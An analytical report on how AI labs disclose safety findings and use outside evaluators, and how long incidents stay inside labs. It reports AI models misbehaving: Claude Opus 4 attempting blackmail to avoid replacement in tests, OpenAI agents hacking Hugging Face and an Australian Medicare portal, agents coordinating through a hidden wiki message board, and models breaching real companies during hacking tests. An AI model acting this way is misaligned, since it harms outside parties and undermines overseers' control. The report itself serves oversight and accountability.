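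Bostrom's types help a lab decide what it can safely release. If researchers find a string of characters that makes a model ignore its safeguards, the string itself is a data hazard. The lab can remove it from the paper and still report that such strings exist, how often they work and which defences failed. Redaction is less useful against an idea hazard, such as the knowledge that a certain kind of attack is possible, because the paper's title may already reveal the idea.

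Publication also helps the people who defend against attacks. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, analysed when it helps them more than it helps attackers. They asked whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether each could understand and apply it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will look for a solution once they know of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws usually have good solutions that are easy to spread, because a company can write a correction and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same holds for AI, since no software update can stop people from believing a forged video.

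When the people who can act on a cryptographic weakness are easy to identify, a lab can tell them first and publish after a short delay. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic model helped find an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. It then published its results and announced the attack on the American standards body's public mailing list at the same time.

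A second release went less smoothly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described a quantum attack on some of the underlying problems that was faster than earlier attacks only at key sizes far larger than those in use. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that outside cryptographers and the US government had received drafts, and that speculation about the papers had alarmed cryptocurrency investors the weekend before the release. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had a draft, said publicly before the release that he did not believe the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. He later asked why Anthropic had left this reassurance to "random folks like me". The company could have announced early that deployed systems were safe, which would have given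 attackers almost no help, and withheld the method until the papers came out.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop giving the company's models mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* repeats this from The Information, which saw an internal message. OpenAI has not confirmed it. Work on breaking encryption reportedly continues on a "need to know" basis. The rule goes further than delaying publication because it would prevent some knowledge from being produced. That makes sense only if others are unlikely to find the same knowledge soon.

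Recent experience suggests that separate teams might find the same flaws. Researchers at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, and another firm, Wiz, found them independently. Disclosure also proved dangerous. Attempts to exploit the flaws surged, and some organisations took their sites offline even though PHP had issued emergency fixes.

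When a finding is an information hazard, a lab is justified in delaying publication if a remedy exists but takes time to spread, and in publishing only part of the finding if researchers can separate the warning from the dangerous details. Withholding the finding from the public is defensible when there is no remedy and attackers are unlikely to make the discovery themselves, as with a new recipe for a biological weapon. Even then, the lab should confidentially tell the people responsible for defence.

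### Helping competitors

A lab may also fear that its safety research will make rival models more capable, and some of it would. Researchers working on scalable oversight, for example, look for ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check, and better supervision also improves training.

The hardest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Paul Christiano, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to give an AI system goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score *r* that predicts these choices, usually through the formula

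P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each output an even chance. If A scores two points higher, it gives A about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model to produce outputs with high scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was successful safety research, but it also turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained with this method to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, relied on the method, and its success brought a lot of money into the race to build stronger models.

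Critics conclude that the research left less time to solve harder safety problems. In a 2023 review, Christiano argued that the method had only a limited effect on the pace of AI, and that researchers needed a basic technique that worked before they could study the more difficult cases. This seems right, since the idea is simple and other groups would probably have reached it, but it leaves open how much harm an earlier commercial boom did.

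Withholding the right research would have been difficult. In 2017 nobody could know that training models on human feedback would make chatbots profitable, so a rule to publish safety work and withhold capability work would probably have allowed its publication. Partial release would not have helped either, because the central idea can be explained in a paragraph. Labs can more easily publish a method's failures without the method itself. Developers who read that human ratings reward flattery learn what to watch for but get little help in building a stronger model.

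Commercial advantage can justify withholding a full training recipe or delaying its publication. It is a much weaker reason to hide a fault or a safeguard, because rivals will build powerful models anyway and the public is safer if those rivals know about both. A six-month delay is also long in a field where a lab may release several models in a year. Companies in other industries have also been tempted to treat safety as a competitive advantage. Self-driving car companies, for example, have guarded their crash data.

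### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published information that it admitted would help its competitors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements of how well the company's models had learned during pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5. Labs usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI did not release its training data or its methods.

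The measure is log-perplexity. As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average, over all *N* tokens of a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Lower values are better. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of 0.76 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens (e^0.76 ≈ 2.1). OpenAI used a sample of its internal code that it had kept out of training.

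| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached; further major capabilities expected, of unknown kind |

Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as a model's log-perplexity falls, though nobody can predict which ones. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable. He therefore proposes that labs agree on a limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning. The proposal depends on publication, because labs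 cannot keep to a common limit if each hides how close it is.

The measure has weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists. It does not count improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. It is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits the word in two and gives each part 1/2. Both have predicted the word equally well, but the first scores 1.39 per token and the second 0.69. An Anthropic model would therefore appear closer to a fixed limit than an equally capable OpenAI model. Measuring per byte of text would largely remove this difference.

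*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, recounts that Microsoft soon followed with its own figure. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the same test text and divides text into the same tokens, so its result of 0.819 was directly comparable to OpenAI's. Other labs would need a shared test before their results could be compared.

The figures did reveal something about OpenAI's strategy. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite coming out almost three years apart, and thezvi infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A competitor would have valued knowing this at the time. By late 2026 the older figures had lost much of their commercial value, but the latest ones, which matter most for a common limit, had not. OpenAI disclosed them anyway, which suggests that other labs could do the same.

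### Reputation and legal exposure

Anthropic did not immediately publish equivalent figures, and the blogger thezvi suggests that securities law may be a reason. The company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period", when firms limit what they say, until 14 December. Investors might also ask why a number important enough to publish was missing from the sale documents. This is conjecture, and thezvi doubts that he can judge how serious the risk is. If it is correct, it would justify waiting until December.

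For legal reasons, a lab also has to remove private information from logs of real conversations before anyone outside reads them. Fear of being sued over a fault is a different problem, because the findings that could support a lawsuit are the ones the public most needs. Strauss and colleagues recommend legal protection for companies that give researchers access to such data. This protection would weaken the incentive to stay silent, but legislators would have to draft it so that it did not also excuse the underlying harm.

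Embarrassment is rarely a good reason to withhold research. A lab may reasonably take time to check a result that reflects badly on its model, but it should check flattering results just as carefully. If DeepMind did hold back results because Gemini compared poorly, the papers it published give too favourable a picture. Having to supply a solution along with the problem, as the former OpenAI researcher described, has a similar effect because it blocks warnings about problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

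### When candour is punished

Labs have some grounds for expecting unfair treatment. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described alarming behaviour in the company's own tests. In one invented scenario the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In others, when users were committing serious wrongdoing and the instructions told the model to take initiative, it locked the users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police. Many news stories presented these results as evidence that Claude was unusually dangerous. Some readers thought Anthropic was advertising this reporting of users as a feature, although the card called it one of the "concerning extremes" of the model's behaviour.

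Anthropic drew bad publicity because it had looked for blackmail by Claude and reported it, while a developer that ran no such tests had nothing to explain. If companies often get bad publicity for such reports, their legal and communications departments will learn to advise against publishing unflattering findings. Yet bad publicity is a reason to explain a finding better, by stating how artificial the test was and how other models behave in it. Anthropic later ran similar tests on models from several other companies and found blackmail there too, but the first headlines had already linked the problem to Claude. If several developers published their results together, it would be harder to single out the most open one. The labs could arrange this through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, or a regulator could require every developer to run and report the same tests. The American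 state laws leave the choice of tests largely to the companies.

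## What can outside evaluators see, and what may they publish?

A lab unwilling to publish a finding may still show it to an outside evaluator. Organisations such as METR read confidential documents, question staff and test unreleased models, then publish their conclusions with as much of the evidence as the lab allows. Some now work as embedded evaluators, meaning they work inside a lab and use its internal systems.

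Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gives evaluators deep access because some of its safety information is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. The company relies on them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluator sees enough and can publish freely.

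### From a lab's files to the public

Suppose the lab in the invented example keeps its engineers' page about the cheating model in a confidential file. The page can reach the public through an evaluator, but it could be left out at any of several steps.

The lab and the evaluator first agree on a contract that sets out which models, dates and questions the evaluator may examine, and what it may publish. If the contract covers only this year's models, the evaluator will not see a page about an older model that cheated. Reuters saw one contract whose wording can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

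The lab then gives the evaluator access. An evaluator who can search the lab's files might find the page, but one who receives a folder of selected documents will see it only if someone included it. Next, the evaluator writes a private report for the lab, perhaps quoting the page in full, and the lab marks what it wants removed. The two sides may agree on vaguer wording, replacing a precise description of the faulty grader with "we saw cheating in one training task".

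Before publishing, the evaluator also writes a short redaction statement telling readers whether the lab removed anything and whether the missing material matters to the conclusions. In this example, the public learns that a model cheated, but without enough detail for another lab to check its own graders.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams and sample data from earlier tests. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. METR followed up in writing and in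 interviews, asking, for instance, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

Because METR had both versions of the report, it could see what Anthropic had removed. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ between generations, and the public version showed where each redaction was. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers that METR had used the company's estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4. Anthropic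 did not publish the estimate itself.

METR's review improved the report before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published review listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. However, readers of the final report cannot see everything that was wrong with the first version. In March 2026 METR dealt with this problem by reviewing two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and publishing both reviews (METR, 2026). It advised readers to use the review of the original version. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

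Reviews of this kind can also create records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Some of those answers may have put into words what only a few employees knew.

A reviewer who has read the private text can also tell the public when a conclusion was a close call. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was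 speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. The public sentence was not false, but it omitted this uncertainty.

### Four companies and a silent exit

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR used the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had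 no right to approve it, which METR considers a real advance on earlier agreements.

However, each company kept the right to approve the release of its information, and until it did so, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. If five companies joined such a project and one left when its results looked alarming, readers would see four fairly reassuring results and never hear of the fifth. There is no sign that this happened, but under these terms readers would not know if it had.

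The other protection concerned redactions. METR mentioned them only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. So even where METR stated that the companies had removed nothing else important, they may have removed less important details.

### Six days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators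 could therefore describe what the agents did but not judge how well OpenAI had responded.

The evaluators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. In their first private report, they raised questions about how the company had put together the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts on a third visit in mid-August. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

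The investigators learned only on the third visit that a recurring term in the messages was an agent's name. They had taken it for a phase of a project, and could easily have published the mistake if the inquiry had ended after two days. To its credit, OpenAI supplied more data when the investigators asked. But they had to notice the gaps themselves, and OpenAI had originally expected them to work from the first set of records.

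The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Outside readers cannot check these paraphrases against the originals. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In their redaction statement, they said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

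### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the contract negotiations, reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having lab employees observe the evaluators at work, and stopping anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

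Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

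Neither reply really contradicts the Reuters report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI may not need to approve a full text if it can remove anything confidential, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential. Still, the fear of leaks is reasonable, since someone who has seen one lab's training methods can't forget them at the next lab. A ban on simultaneous work would reduce that risk but leave fewer people able to compare labs.

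In September, evaluators published an open letter demanding, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access to labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Later that month, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work, which left the labs and the evaluators they had chosen to negotiate the details in private.

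### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 14 October, METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic announced new terms the next day. Reuters reported that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with the six much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment.

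Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and are also given employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in this tier so far. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

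METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Withholding customer data protects people's private conversations, but it also hides much of the evidence of how models fail in ordinary use. Legal privilege could become a larger gap in METR's access, because if a company has its lawyers investigate an incident, some of the most revealing documents may become privileged.

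Anthropic compares its programme to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station examiners permanently on the premises. The daily routine is similar, but METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away.

### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, showed how much a lab can redact without changing an evaluator's main conclusion. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models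 about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said so at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted that it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing their content. This work had begun before METR received its employee-like access, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, so we cannot infer from this episode how the narrower terms announced in October will work.

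METR still published a lot that outsiders had not known. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes several unreleased models and gives the months in which Anthropic finished training them. It also reports that staff who used the strongest one estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic did remove the analysis of what might slow progress down, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers most needed that analysis to judge how soon recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own, better successors, might happen.

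Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what was driving the acceleration would have been commercially sensitive and could have shown other labs how to go faster, which would have increased the risks that worried METR.

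This argument is stronger than most appeals to trade secrets because the facts that are commercially secret are also the ones that would be hazardous to publish. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest motivated any particular redaction. A second evaluator could help by reading the same evidence and publishing only whether it agreed with METR. This would give the public a second opinion while revealing almost nothing to competitors.

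### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns.

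Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

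The rule on conversations protects OpenAI from rumours and faulty recollections, but it makes unrecorded knowledge especially hard to publish. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a grader was faulty, and nobody had written it down, Apollo would have to demonstrate the fault itself or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing the claim.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December and access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because outsiders have no other way to study them. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's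 board, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep an alarming result from the people who oversee them. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

Transluce says this is not the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

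| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, 2025 | The unredacted report, internal documents, interviews | Anthropic's checklist answers stay private |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models of four companies, with non-public information about their use | Each company approves its own non-public information and may leave silently |
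| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts; more than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI may redact non-public information and allows 30 quotations of the agents' reasoning |
| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, without customer data, privileged documents or architecture | Redactions in narrow categories, which METR may criticise |
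| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

### Does dependence on access soften reports?

METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations with the companies had to some extent influenced the project's design, including the silent exit, and had made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In the inquiry at OpenAI, the investigators knew they might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected how they drafted and edited the report. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases.

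Leaving out claims one cannot defend is ordinary good practice. It becomes a bias only if evaluators apply a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, and METR's admission does not rule this out. The missing comparisons seem a greater loss, because METR had examined the internal models of four competing companies at the same time, which hardly anyone else can do, and a regulator with limited staff would want to know which of the four most needed attention.

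However, METR has published a good deal of criticism of the labs. It questioned Anthropic's alignment tests for Opus 4.6 and its judgement about the early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Updates*, METR and Redwood also found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, as METR had earlier in Anthropic's. Anthropic did not exclude METR after the criticism of March 2026, and gave it much more access that October. This suggests that softening criticism affects emphasis and secondary findings more than main conclusions, at least at METR. The evidence is limited, though, because readers can't see the criticisms that evaluators drop before publication.

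METR may also be in an unusually strong position to publish unwelcome findings. It does not accept payment for this work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although labs give it free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI inquiry. In the six months to August 2026 it raised funding commitments of about $71 million. A smaller evaluator that depends on fees from labs would find it harder to publish such findings. Labs also choose their evaluators, so they can influence what the public reads without pressuring anyone, by inviting back the organisations whose reports they liked.

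Redaction statements give some protection against this, because a company that removes too much has to accept a public note about it. They don't help if the company never invites the evaluator back. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, which should reduce that risk because developers cannot refuse them, though a developer will presumably still choose its auditor.

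## How long do serious incidents stay inside a lab?

An evaluator can ask about an incident only once someone at the lab has noticed it. The detection lag is the time it takes the lab to learn of an incident, and the disclosure lag is the time it then takes to tell people outside. A lab may tell the organisation whose systems its model broke into long before it tells the public, so there are often two disclosure lags.

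In 2026, models from at least four labs broke into outside computer systems during tests or training. Enough dates are now public to measure both lags for several of these incidents.

### Five incidents

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives the fullest timeline. Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about something else the agents were doing. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials and reported them to Hugging Face, which recognised some as credentials it had replaced after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

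Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs a slower case from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. On 19 June an unreleased OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where agency staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke publicly about the breach on 24 September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence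 that the agent reached patient records.

The breaches at Anthropic and Google both began with a fault in a test set-up that gave models access to the internet. Both companies, like OpenAI and Meta, worked with Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models' hacking skills. Some models that were supposed to attack a fictional target broke into real organisations instead. PBS reports that Anthropic's earliest case dates from April. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July and identified three breaches the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations, but could reach only two. It published its findings on 30 July. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident.

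Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the labs concerned in late July. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Google said it had contacted the companies but did not say when.

In the fifth case, OpenAI agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board, writing about 18,000 posts starting in May. No one has reported a break-in. Outside researchers discovered the posts, and Reuters published their findings in early September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays another Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

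| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI: Medicare portal | Anthropic: test breaches | Google: test breaches | OpenAI: German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April | May | From May |
| **Lab knew** | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July | Late July at the latest | Unknown; weeks before publication |
| **Affected party or government told** | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July (two of three reached) | Unknown | Unknown |
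| **Made public** | Breach: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July | 24 September | 30 July | 18 September | Early September |
| **Made public by** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The Australian prime minister | Anthropic | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | Outside researchers, through Reuters |
| **Detection lag** | 9 days from the start of the breach | Up to 54 days | About three to four months for the earliest | Up to about three months | Unknown |
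| **Disclosure lag: affected party** | Same day | At least 29 days | 3 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Disclosure lag: public** | 1 day | At least 43 days | 6 days | At least seven weeks | Weeks |

Only Anthropic was the first to report its own incident. OpenAI quickly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but it had little choice, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces that led to OpenAI. Anthropic's six days are better evidence of willingness to disclose, because two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions and Anthropic could probably have kept them secret for much longer.

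These figures probably understate how long incidents usually stay inside labs, because nobody can measure the lag for an incident that is still secret. OpenAI was still reviewing its old records in late September and expected to notify more organisations, according to CNA's *OpenAI's models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports*. That month it also published six less serious cases of misbehaviour, 38 to 114 days after discovering them, based on the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. One of the cases dated back to October 2025.

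### The early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, but some of its staff had seen the behaviour behind it more than six weeks before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test and found they were using the message board and a shared piece of software to move around the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the next day responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of the software. They took the software offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version.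 On 6 July they reported the underlying flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had internet access again.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the intrusion while it was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring, which failed to alert the researchers running the tests. But at least two groups of employees knew that agents were communicating through the message board, and that knowledge could have prevented the attack. OpenAI says that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

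The responders also seem to have treated the July compromise mainly as a software fault. They repaired the fault competently, but the models still tended to look for a way out and soon found another. OpenAI has since drawn up rules to help such knowledge reach the right people. They specify which kinds of model behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond and who may halt the work.

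The staff on call in June could easily have mistaken strange network activity during a hacking test for the test itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and notes that OpenAI made this judgement with hindsight. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of these decisions, since METR and Redwood's inquiry did not cover the company's response.

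### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic had had the evidence in its files since April. The company eventually reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Fortune (2026), but it had identified all three breaches by the second day of the review. The detection lag of three to four months therefore reflects when Anthropic started looking more than how hard the breaches were to find. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review, which covered billions of runs.

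Both companies started looking after the Hugging Face attack became public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this about the Medicare case at an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. It then told Irregular, which told the other labs within days, so Google may have learned of its own breaches this way. The dates fit, although none of the companies has confirmed that Google did. If so, Hugging Face's prompt announcement helped several labs detect incidents sooner, and the other victims would have waited longer without it.

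### Deciding what counts as an incident

OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure. It said it had regarded the wiki posts as an example of misalignment, much like others it had already described in its research. The distinction is reasonable, because the attack harmed another company and the posts looked like a curious finding. But it meant that no deadline applied to the posts.

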